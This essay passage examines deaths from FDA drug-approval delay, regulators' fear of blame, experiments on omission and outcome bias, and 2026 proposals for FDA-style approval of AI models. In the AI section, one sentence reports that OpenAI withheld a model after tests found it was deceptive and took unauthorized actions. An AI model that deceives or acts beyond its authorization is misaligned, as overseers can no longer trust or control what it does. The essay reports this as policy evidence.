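Most estimates of deaths from delay concern single drugs. Econlib repeats Wardell's estimate for nitrazepam, a fairly safe sleeping pill. More than 3,700 Americans, or about 740 a year, may have died from more dangerous pills because they had to wait five years longer than the British. Nitrazepam itself seems never to have gone on general sale in the United States, so the five years probably measure the wait for a close relative. Many deaths from the older pills were suicides, and some of those people would presumably have found another method, which would lower the estimate.

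The Competitive Enterprise Institute's figures are much larger. It blames a delay of more than three years in approving misoprostol, which protects the stomach from bleeding, for 8,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. It says the delay in approving streptokinase, which dissolves blood clots in the arteries of the heart, may have caused more than 10,000 deaths a year. The institute gives no calculation for either number.

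Readers can reconstruct the streptokinase figure from the number of lives that treatment saves, the length of the delay and the share of patients who would have received the drug.

The Italian GISSI trial, published in February 1986, tested streptokinase in heart attack patients. Within three weeks of the heart attack, 13.0% of the patients who received ordinary care had died, compared with 10.7% of those who also received streptokinase. The drug saved about 2.3 lives for every 100 patients treated. The FDA approved this use in November 1987, a delay of about 21 months after the trial. Suppose, as a round number, that 600,000 Americans a year reached a hospital with a heart attack.

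| Share who would have received streptokinase because of approval | Lives saved per year | Lives saved over 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 9,900 | 17,400 |
| 37% | 5,100 | 8,900 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 2,400 |

Doctors would have had to treat nearly three-quarters of these patients to reach the institute's figure. The Italian doctors enrolled only about 37% of the heart attack patients admitted to their units, since many had arrived too late or were too likely to bleed. Approval would probably have extended treatment to an even smaller share, because streptokinase was already on the American market for other kinds of blood clot and doctors could legally give it to heart attack patients without waiting for the FDA. The FDA's delay could have harmed only patients whose doctors waited. It may still have caused thousands of deaths, but more than 10,000 a year is implausible.

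This estimate depends mainly on the assumed share of patients treated, because the trial measured the drug's effect and the delay is known from the dates, but nobody observed how doctors would have behaved. Counting from before February 1986 makes the delay longer, but implies that the FDA should have approved the drug on much weaker evidence.

A large American trial published in 1995 found that misoprostol prevented about 40% of serious stomach complications among arthritis patients taking painkillers. If it prevented the same share of deaths, it could save 8,000 lives a year, the low end of the institute's range, only if 20,000 people a year would otherwise die and all of them took the drug. But a widely quoted estimate from the late 1990s put all deaths from these painkillers among American arthritis patients at 16,500 a year. Even the low end is therefore too high, before allowing for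 patients who were never prescribed misoprostol or who stopped taking it because it gave them diarrhea.

Beta blockers, which slow the heart, are the critics' best case but also a warning. At the 1973 hearings, Peltzman named practolol as a drug that British patients had and Americans lacked. It suited some people with asthma who could not tolerate propranolol, the only beta blocker then on sale in the United States. Wardell later estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Trials published in 1981 showed that other beta blockers prevented deaths after heart attacks, so he was right about this family of drugs. But practolol damaged the eyes of some British patients and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Anyone estimating the harm from the American delay in 1973 would have counted the drug's benefits but not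 these injuries.

Gieringer tried to count both errors. He estimated that FDA delay caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, and that the agency's greater strictness compared with foreign regulators prevented 5,000 to 10,000. His lowest figure for deaths caused is twice his highest for deaths prevented. Deaths from delay would still be higher if his estimates contained fairly large mistakes, but perhaps not if they contained one as large as counting every heart attack patient as a user of streptokinase. The record supports the view that delay killed more Americans than the extra caution saved during the 1960s and 1970s, but it doesn't support any particular death toll.

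### How sure should the FDA be?

Even without a foreign country for comparison, researchers can calculate how much evidence a drug should need. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) does this for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

A useless drug sometimes passes a trial by luck. The usual standard lets only 2.5% of useless drugs pass. A lower standard would let more useless drugs through but reject fewer good ones. The best standard depends on how bad each mistake is, just as the release threshold depends on *H* and *B*.

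Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the harm of rejecting a good drug by the severity of the disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease).

The formula weights years lived with disability by severity, and its result runs from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for certain death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They estimated the harm of approving a useless drug by applying the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer approving a useless drug is somewhat worse than rejecting a good one. They looked for the approval bar and the number of trial patients that would minimize total expected harm, including harm to patients in the trial and to those waiting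 for it to finish.

| Disease | Severity | Best rate of false approval | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.06 | 1.5% | 2,343 |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% | 2,374 |
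| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | 2,447 |

The 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the five at the bottom of the table. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version in the *Journal of Econometrics*, gives an optimal standard of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

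Critics who quote the pancreatic figure rarely mention the last column. A conventional trial with a 90% chance of recognizing a good drug needs 1,345 patients in each group. The best trial is larger than that for 22 of the 25 diseases, because missing a good drug does so much harm that a better chance of recognizing it is worth the wait. The analysis supports the complaint that the FDA sets the approval threshold too high for deadly diseases, but not that its trials are too big.

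The 27.9% also depends on assuming, before the trial begins, that each drug has an even chance of working. Most drugs for pancreatic cancer that reached large trials have failed. If the chance is 30%, the same formula gives a best rate of about 11%, and if it is 10%, about 4%. If a pancreatic cancer drug's side effects are twice as harmful as those of medical treatment in general, the best rate falls to about 13%. The conclusion that dying patients should accept weaker evidence still holds after these changes, though the gap is much smaller than the elevenfold one between 27.9% and 2.5%.

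The FDA has since addressed such starting assumptions in draft guidance on trials that formally combine new results with what researchers already knew. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the agency's treatment of that earlier knowledge as information rather than personal belief. On that view, the assumption that a cancer drug has an even chance of working would need support from earlier studies.

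The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks that Montazerhodjat and Lo understate the harm caution does. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), he rightly points out that they treat the supply of new drugs as fixed, although expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs. He is also right that they use one approval standard for everyone with a disease, although some patients are much sicker than average. Like other critics, he also holds that wrongful approvals get corrected, while "with rare exceptions" needless refusals never are. That is an overstatement, because companies often collect more evidence and apply again.

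### Fast reviews and weak evidence

The drug lag eventually reversed. Downing and colleagues (2012, *New England Journal of Medicine*) compared the FDA with its European and Canadian counterparts for new drugs approved from 2001 through 2010. The FDA's median review took 322 days, against 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64% were approved in the United States first, as were 86% of those approved in both the United States and Canada.

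This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that blame makes American officials slower than anyone else. But Downing and colleagues measured the time from application to approval, which leaves out the years of trials before a company applies and the drugs that companies abandoned because the trials would have cost too much. A regulator could review applications quickly and still require too much evidence.

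For cancer drugs, though, the FDA has often required fairly little evidence. KevinMD's *The FDA's epic regulatory failure* (2015) describes a study which found that the agency approved two-thirds of recent cancer drugs without evidence that they helped patients live longer or better. The trials had measured substitutes for those outcomes, such as whether a tumor shrank. For 57% of all the cancer drugs, later studies either found no gain in survival or left the effect unknown. An unknown effect may still be real, so these findings don't show that most of the approvals were wrong. But they do show that the FDA's actual standard for deadly cancers was already much looser than the 2.5% rule implies. A good part of the relaxation that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend may already have happened through the acceptance of substitute outcomes.

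The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers an explanation that fits both the delays and the haste. He argues, most fully in *Reputation and Power* (2010), that FDA officials protect the agency's reputation among several audiences at once, including Congress, doctors, scientists, companies and patients. Approving a drug puts that reputation at risk in a way that is hard to undo, whereas an official who waits can still approve the drug later. So she waits as long as she expects to learn something worth more than the criticism that waiting brings. Organized patients and interested reporters increase that criticism, so she decides sooner.

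In 2002, Carpenter studied 450 drugs that the FDA had reviewed since the late 1970s. The agency approved drugs faster when the disease received more news coverage and when its richest patient group had more money. Coverage and money may partly reflect how serious a disease is, which would be a good reason to hurry, but the pattern is hard to explain if officials fear only one kind of mistake. It also suggests that needless delay fell mainly on patients with obscure diseases and no lobby, so the agency's average delay would understate theirs.

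### What happened when the pressure changed

If blame drives officials' decisions, changing what they are blamed for should change how they decide. AIDS was the first large test of this. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. Later that month, the agency issued rules to speed up the development of drugs for life-threatening illnesses. *The FDA's Dr. Nos* (Cohrssen and Miller, 2016) describes a national committee that then heard from AIDS and cancer patients willing to accept greater risks, and recommended approving such drugs at the earliest possible point in their development. FDA officials resisted most of the committee's proposals, but in 1991 they approved didanosine, an AIDS drug, on early evidence from blood tests.

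The timing doesn't fit the blame theory perfectly. The FDA had approved zidovudine, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987 after a review of less than four months, and the movement that organized the protest began only that month. Officials could evidently move quickly when an epidemic was killing people who had no other treatment. The protests probably did more to change the rules for later drugs than to get the first one approved.

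In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return the agency promised to finish most reviews by set deadlines, initially twelve months for an ordinary drug and six for an important one. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve an ordinary new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* claims that the fees reduced needless refusals without causing more wrongful approvals, because the share of drugs later withdrawn did not rise. The GAO found that safety withdrawals went from 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. Those percentages represent six and nine drugs, too few to show whether the rate rose. A cost-benefit study by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access saved well over 100,000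 years of life, and that withdrawn drugs caused the loss of about 56,000 even under extreme assumptions. By those estimates, approval had been too slow before the fees.

But the fees made missed deadlines visible to everyone and, at the same time, paid for hundreds of new staff. Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that the number of reviewers explained faster approval well, while the source of their salaries made little difference. Reviews had also begun to speed up before 1992. Much of the old delay may have come from having too few people to read the applications.

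The deadlines also brought problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning later. FDA staff replied that the study had misclassified some drugs, and Carpenter's team corrected its data but stood by the main finding. Few drugs were involved, and reviewers may leave the hardest cases until last. Still, the result is what one would expect if missing a deadline brought immediate blame and a bad approval brought blame only years later, if at all.

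Cohrssen and Miller give a more personal account of why approvals sped up. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer drug group, had a reputation as an obstructionist until his wife developed ovarian cancer in 2012. After that he called himself an advocate for patients, and approval times fell. If her illness explains the faster approvals, it changed his approach by showing him the delay from a patient's side, since the criticism he faced from Congress had not changed. But Congress had also created a faster route for promising drugs that summer, so it is hard to say how much the change in Pazdur mattered.

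The pressure reversed again in 2004, when Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it caused heart attacks and strokes. An FDA medical officer told the Senate Finance Committee that his colleagues had discounted warnings from the agency's safety researchers. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, said that health and safety had to be the agency's only concern. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order new safety studies and label changes after approval. The agency approved 36 new drugs in 2004, 20 in 2005 and 18 in 2007. This fall may not reflect the caution that critics would predict, because 2004 had been an unusually good year, companies were having trouble finding new drugs, and approvals recovered to 39 in 2012. The new powers may even have made early approval easier to defend, because officials could now act on what they learned afterwards.

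The pandemic put regulators under pressure to act quickly. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits." Everyone could see the harm from each month of waiting, so this is good evidence that speed can be very valuable, but not about drugs whose delays get no public attention.

Eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys, shows how strong the pressure to approve had become by 2016. The FDA approved it that September, although the main study had tested only 12 boys and had no proper comparison group. Families had campaigned for the drug, and a senior official, Janet Woodcock, overruled the reviewers who thought the evidence too weak. Cohrssen and Miller, by contrast, present the case as a needless refusal, complaining that the FDA had asked its advisers narrow questions designed to get negative answers.

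Until 2025, the public usually learned about FDA refusals only from the drug companies. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a letter with its reasons, and it used to keep these letters confidential. In a study published in 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 of the letters with the companies' announcements and found that the companies had disclosed only about 14% of the agency's objections. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 old letters, all for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 more and promised to release new ones promptly.

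That first batch is evidence against Tabarrok's claim that refusals are almost never corrected. Publishing the letters might also increase the blame for needless refusals, because outsiders can see which drugs patients are waiting for and why. It could equally protect officials, because a company can no longer present a refusal as baseless when the letter lists serious faults in its trial. Outsiders can now judge a refusal on more than the company's complaint, but it is too early to tell whether this changes officials' decisions.

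By 2025 the FDA was getting blamed for refusals. In May it turned down elamipretide, a treatment for the very rare Barth syndrome, which weakens the heart and muscles. Families and members of Congress protested, and in September the agency approved it on weaker evidence, subject to further study. In July, after patients had died of liver failure, the FDA pressed the company Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same muscle disease as eteplirsen. Parents and conservative commentators attacked the decision. Within about ten days the agency let shipments resume for boys who could still walk. The official responsible was Vinay Prasad, who ten years earlier had co-written the study of cancer drugs approved without evidence that they prolonged life. He resigned the day after that decision but was back within two weeks.

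In February 2026 the FDA declined to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine, then reversed its decision the same month after a public dispute. Unlike in the other two disputes, nobody could name the people who would catch flu without the vaccine, but a large company complained on their behalf.

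## Experiments on blame for acting and for failing to act

Researchers can't use the drug record to separate the effect of fear of blame from the effects of staff shortages or one official's distrust of drug companies. They can come closer with experiments, by describing two equal harms and varying only whether someone caused the harm by acting or let it happen by doing nothing. Psychologists use the term *omission bias* for the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, or to avoid acting even when doing nothing is more dangerous.

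### How much risk people accept from a vaccine

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students about a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children, who weren't necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students named the highest vaccine death rate the government should tolerate in a compulsory program. Someone who counted all deaths equally would accept 9 in 10,000, because the program would still save one child in every 10,000. Only 9% of the students went that high. Another 57% set a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no vaccine deaths.

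Some students objected to compulsion, which is reasonable and not omission bias. But Ritov and Baron also asked them to suppose that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The share accepting the maximum risk then rose from 9% to 47%, although the program was just as compulsory and saved just as many lives. Raising the price of the vaccine from $2 to $10 per child changed hardly anyone's answer.

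In another experiment, 24 students set limits on vaccine deaths, both for vaccinating their own child and for supporting a vaccination law. The averages were 5.5 and 5.8 deaths per 10,000, so choosing as a parent or as a citizen made little difference. A limit of 5.5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 flu deaths treats a death from the vaccine as about 1.8 times as bad as a death from the flu.

This estimate depends heavily on how researchers ask the question and average the answers. When Ritov and Baron asked 40 other students how many flu deaths would justify a vaccine that kills 10 children in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584, which suggests a weight of 258. But a single student who wrote 100,000, meaning "never," could have produced nearly all of that average. The other 39 would then have averaged 86, for a weight of about 9. The direction of the bias is still the same in both experiments.

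Missing information made the students even more reluctant to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron told them that 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, that no test could identify these children, and that the overall risk was unchanged. The average limit for one's own child fell from 5.5 to 4.4. Telling them about a similar group susceptible to the flu had no significant effect. The students evidently wanted more information before acting, but not before doing nothing, even when nobody could supply it. An official deciding whether to release an AI model can always think of some missing fact of this kind, such as which criminals will use it.

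Scholars disagree about whether this reluctance is a mistake. Ritov and Baron argue that it is, because the vaccine lowers every child's risk and so every child would want it. Some philosophers reply that killing is worse than letting die, but Ritov and Baron answer that this view rests on the same intuitions that are in dispute. Their argument is strongest when the same people face the risks of acting and of not acting. It is weaker for an AI model that benefits its users but also helps criminals rob other people, because the potential victims might well prefer that the government keep it off the market.

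### Judging the person who decides

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron gave 57 students a story about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing. In another the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. In both versions he wants the opponent to get sick, and the opponent does. Sixty-five percent of the students thought staying silent was less immoral than recommending the dressing, and one student thought it was worse. In a story about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent, 68% judged silence less harshly than lying, and nobody judged it more harshly. Students who made the distinction often said that the silent person hadn't really caused the harm.

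Unlike regulators, though, these characters want to hurt somebody. The effect was also weaker when Spranca and colleagues made it clearer that the silent character had the same intention. In those versions, he was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it, and the witness was about to lie when she heard the police reach the false conclusion themselves. Only 12 of 35 students judged the act more harshly in at least one story. The wording and the rating method had also changed, so the clearer intention may not explain the whole drop.

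Another experiment by Spranca and colleagues comes closer to a regulator's choice. They asked 48 students to consider an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a treatment that prevents this but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. The students rated treating and doing nothing from the viewpoint of a physician, a patient and a public health official, on a scale from −100 (the worst possible decision) to 100 (the best). They then rated both options with the two risks reversed.

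| Decision-maker | Doing nothing when that is riskier | Treating when that is riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | −38.0 | −51.5 |
| Patient | −34.9 | −51.9 |
| Public health official | −38.4 | −68.1 |

The gap was widest for the official, but the differences between the three roles were small enough to be due to chance. Most students still preferred the safer option. Students mistakenly rated the riskier inaction above the safer treatment in 13% of comparisons, and the riskier treatment above the safer inaction in 2%. One student who preferred inaction explained that after treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

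### Later replications

These were small studies of students, who usually saw both versions of a story side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans online and showed each person only one version of each. People who read about the harmful act still rated it as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. This is a moderate difference, meaning that a random reader of the act version would give a harsher rating than a random reader of the other version roughly 63% of the time. Readers also held the person who acted more responsible, but they expected the person who did nothing to feel slightly more regret, which counts against the idea that acts seem worse because people regret them more.

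The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of about the same size, 0.45 standard deviations. The plausible range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. This fits the treatment experiment, where people disliked harmful acts more but seldom chose the riskier option to avoid them.

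The vaccine results are more controversial. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether those studies measured omission bias. One objection Jamison and colleagues describe is that people find it hard to trade one small probability against another, and that researchers should simply ask whether they would vaccinate. The weight jumped from 1.8 to 258 between two versions of the vaccine question, which supports this criticism. The criticism doesn't affect the tennis and witness stories, which involve no probabilities.

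### Blame for bad luck

People also judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students about a doctor who decides to go ahead with a heart operation. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both cases.

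Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this story with 692 people and gave each of them only one ending. Ratings of the doctor's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of more than one standard deviation. A gap remained even among the 44 people who said the outcome shouldn't count. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. People judged a failure more harshly when someone had chosen for another person, as a regulator always does. This is strong evidence of outcome bias, but it comes from a single story.

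Outcome bias makes an approval that goes wrong look like a worse decision than it was, while a refusal often leaves no outcome to judge. In Baron and Hershey's experiments with gambles, people judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out badly than when it turned out well. Britain's experience with new drugs exposed FDA officials to this kind of comparison by showing what a drug did after it was approved.

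But outcome bias also rewards risks that pay off. With an 8% death rate, the doctor who operates can expect an average rating of

0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45 ≈ 1.70,

which is only about 0.1 below the rating for a success. An official who cared about her average rating would hardly notice the difference. Outcome bias makes officials cautious only if a failure costs them far more than a success earns them. That could easily happen if a bad approval ended a career, while the drug's maker got most of the credit for a good one.

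### Victims with and without names

The critics' argument about visible victims, which a Cato Institute essay repeats, would be stronger if people also cared more about victims they can identify.

*Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found some support for this in a laboratory. Participants compensated people for lost money more generously if the choice of losers was already final than if it was still to come, even though they learned nothing personal about the losers in either case. In a better-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people gave more to one named hungry child than to a cause described in statistics.

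That better-known result did not replicate. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues and found no effect. They estimated that identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses, and their data ruled out a figure much above 0.3%. The laboratory finding about losers who had already been determined came from a different test, so it could still be right.

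The critics don't need the stronger version of their claim. Even someone who cares equally about every death can't blame an official for a death that nobody has connected to her decision. If this ignorance is the main problem, a credible count of deaths from delay might increase blame for needless restriction, even if no victims are named. The count wouldn't have that effect if people care only about victims they can identify. The failed replication makes it somewhat more likely that ignorance is the main problem.

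### Whether officials would respond

Most of these participants were students or paid online volunteers, who lost nothing if they chose badly and had nobody to answer to. Some experiments have made participants answerable to others. *The omission strategy*, a psychology paper, argues that people choose omissions because they expect others to judge them less harshly. It tested this with a game in which one player could take money from another, either directly or by letting a timer run out. Players let the timer run out more often when a third person could punish them. So people can respond strategically to the lower blame for omissions, at least when the stakes are small and punishment is immediate.

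*Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) studied a decision much like the FDA's. Participants judged whether a drug that would help some patients and harm others should be on the market. They were less willing to accept the risk if the drug wasn't already on sale, and this difference was larger when they expected to have to justify their answer. This is the most direct experimental support for the critics' theory, though the participants didn't have a regulator's training, colleagues or career.

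Accountability doesn't always have this effect. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, conclude that it can reduce a bias, leave it alone or make it worse, depending on the circumstances. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability nearly always influences decisions, but not always for the better. People commonly respond by conforming to the views of those they answer to. An official would then lean toward caution if the committee overseeing them was worried about dangerous products, and away from it if the committee was worried about foreign competition.

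A position of responsibility can reverse omission bias. Ritov and Baron cite their earlier work with Hodes, in which people preferred harmful acts to harmful omissions when the decision-maker was responsible for those affected. The 2021 meta-analysis also found tentative signs that the person's role matters. If the public thinks a regulator's job is to stop dangerous products, it may blame her as much for failing to stop one as for causing the harm herself. But the students harshly rated the official who chose the riskier treatment, which suggests the opposite, so the effect of holding office is uncertain.

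These experiments also don't supply values for *a* and *b*, the weights on harm and lost benefit in the formula for an official's release threshold. Students interpret the rating scale for themselves, so a rating of −68 can't be treated as 68 units of blame. A difference of 0.45 standard deviations measures how much two groups' answers overlap, not how many times as much blame one error attracts. Even if researchers could measure the public's blame exactly, officials might hear mostly from a minority with stronger views, such as the 23% who would tolerate no vaccine deaths.

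### Which choice counts as the act

Omission bias favors caution only where release is the act, as it is for American drugs. An official must act to approve a harmful drug but can keep a good one waiting by doing nothing. A formal refusal is also an act, so delay may be the most comfortable choice. Miller's supervisor, for example, wouldn't sign the insulin application but didn't reject it.

Where AI models need no approval before release, a regulator has to act to restrict one. An official who wrongly restricts a model has visibly blocked a useful product. If she wrongly lets one through, people may blame the developer and the criminals who used it for the harm. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov varied the status quo separately from whether somebody acted. They found that people always judged an act with the worse result more harshly than an omission with the worse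 result. This suggests that omission bias favors whatever happens when the regulator does nothing, which isn't always keeping products off the market.

Suppose, for illustration, that people blame harm from an act 1.8 times as heavily as equal harm from inaction, the weight from the students' average limit. With the benefit *B* at 10 and the harm *H* at 90, as before, an official who has to approve each AI model will release a model if its probability of danger is at most 10/(10 + 162), or 5.8%. An official who has to designate dangerous models will allow release up to 18/(18 + 90), or about 16.7%. Society's threshold is 10% in both cases, so blame from the same public would make the first official too strict and the second too lenient.

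The legal default doesn't entirely determine which choice people see as the act. If an official has to sign a statement that a model fell below the danger threshold, she has cleared it, and critics can cite her signature after an attack. An agency could therefore reduce omission bias by requiring the official to sign a decision and give reasons by a fixed date, whether or not she restricts the model.

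## The argument by analogy from drugs to AI models

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration might create a review process for powerful AI models. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies would release models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug." He had in mind Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that its developer, Anthropic, had chosen not to release it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that a government testing center had already completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, but companies took part voluntarily.

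The White House retreated the next day, when Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, publicly reassured alarmed technology companies, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reports that when President Trump signed an order on AI testing on June 2, his adviser David Sacks stressed that it "expressly forbids" a new licensing system.

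By the fall, the idea of drug-style approval for AI had returned. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called it "the very least we should have for AI," according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

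### The case against approval

The fullest version of the objection is *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay whose writers had already attacked the idea in 2023. It starts from the deaths that critics attribute to drug delays and the blame asymmetry they think caused those delays, then argues that the same mistake would do more damage with AI. A late drug harms people with one disease, but a single model might help doctors read scans, banks detect fraud and engineers repair software, so delaying it "could slow or stop progress across the entire economy." Many models also last only 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval.

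That last comparison is misleading, because most of those years go to research and trials. The FDA's median review took 322 days in the 2000s. That is still longer than the life of the shortest-lived models, so an AI agency as slow as the FDA would approve some models just as their replacements were ready. A 30-day review would take only 7% to 10% of a model's life.

Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, worries about politics as well as speed. Anthropic had recently been in a dispute with the Department of War, and Castro points out that the dispute would have gone very differently if the government could have held up the company's next model. An official who refused to approve a model to punish its developer would be restricting it needlessly for reasons unrelated to fear of blame, so blaming officials more evenly for visible and invisible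 errors wouldn't help. Castro also thinks models are more like books than drugs, and that Americans have long rejected government approval of books before publication. This objection is one of principle and would stand even if officials judged every risk correctly.

He adds that restriction would achieve little, because criminals could download foreign models instead. If so, the hospital engineers who need a model to find weaknesses in their network could download one too. A good substitute reduces both the benefit and the harm of a restriction, but not equally, since criminals will use any model that works, while a hospital may not trust one from abroad. Another of Gottheimer's bills would bar Chinese models of this kind from government devices, so some defenders might not be allowed to use the substitute.

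In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues that approving AI models would create a false sense of security. A drug's chemistry is fixed, but a model responds to an almost endless range of requests. Even developers with full access to their models can't stop them from making things up, so Lyons doubts that a government program could certify one as safe. This is a good argument against requiring models to be "proven safe," in Hassett's phrase. It is a weaker argument against following the FDA's practice, because the FDA approves drugs with known side effects when it thinks the benefits are larger.

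Lyons would rely on companies' own caution, backed by lawsuits. Anthropic discovered what Mythos could do and held it back without a government order, giving access to a small group of companies so they could improve their defenses. OpenAI also held off on releasing a model this fall, after tests found that it was deceptive and took unauthorized actions. Both companies showed restraint, but a legal requirement matters mainly for a developer that wouldn't, and two careful decisions are little evidence of how the least careful company would behave.

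Lawsuits would discipline that company only if victims could trace the harm to its model and it could afford to pay them. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that nobody can compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe afterwards.

### The case for approval

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, thinks requiring approval for AI models would improve competition. Before the FDA had its modern powers, companies that tested their medicines carefully had higher costs than those that didn't. Mandatory testing removed that disadvantage. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky wants AI developers to carry the same burden of proof as drug companies. She concedes much of the critics' case about officials, writing that regulators have little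 reason to take risks and that their growing caution has made drugs more expensive and slowed innovation. She disagrees with the critics about whether the evidence from mandatory testing justifies these drawbacks.

The AI Now Institute puts even more weight on evidence. Before the FDA, drug companies disclosed little about their products. The agency made them run studies and hand over the results, checked their conclusions with its own analyses, and released much of the information. A field of expertise grew up around it. AI companies now have similar reasons to keep what they know to themselves.

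Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why requiring approval gets companies to produce evidence they wouldn't otherwise gather. A regulator usually wants more certainty than the company does. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has an 80% chance of being safe and is willing to release it at 70%. Without a regulator, it does no more testing. Now suppose a regulator insists on 95%, and that a safe model always passes a test while a dangerous one passes a third of the time. One pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 92%, and a second raises it to 97%. The developer has to run two tests it would have skipped, and together they catch eight out of nine dangerous models.

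A company that will soon need approval for its next product also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Drug companies make most of their profit from new drugs, so they care about their reputation at the FDA even when their current drugs sell well. AI developers replace their models much more often, so they would presumably care at least as much.

Testing also accounts for most of the cost. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that drug companies spend far more on the experiments than on the agency's decision. Hinton says the work behind a drug application costs about $1 billion and treats that as a point in favor of the system, but whether it is one depends on how much the tests reveal. If a dangerous model passed nine times out of ten, the developer in the example would need 15 passes to reach 95% confidence that its model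 was safe, and only if each test could catch dangers that the others missed. In practice, later tests would probably resemble earlier ones, so the public would pay a lot for little information.

### How well the comparison fits

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable and ask whether the most capable AI models meet them. They conclude that most of these conditions are currently missing, but stress that this could change. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove bad products from sale, and the FDA gained the power to review drugs before sale only three decades later.

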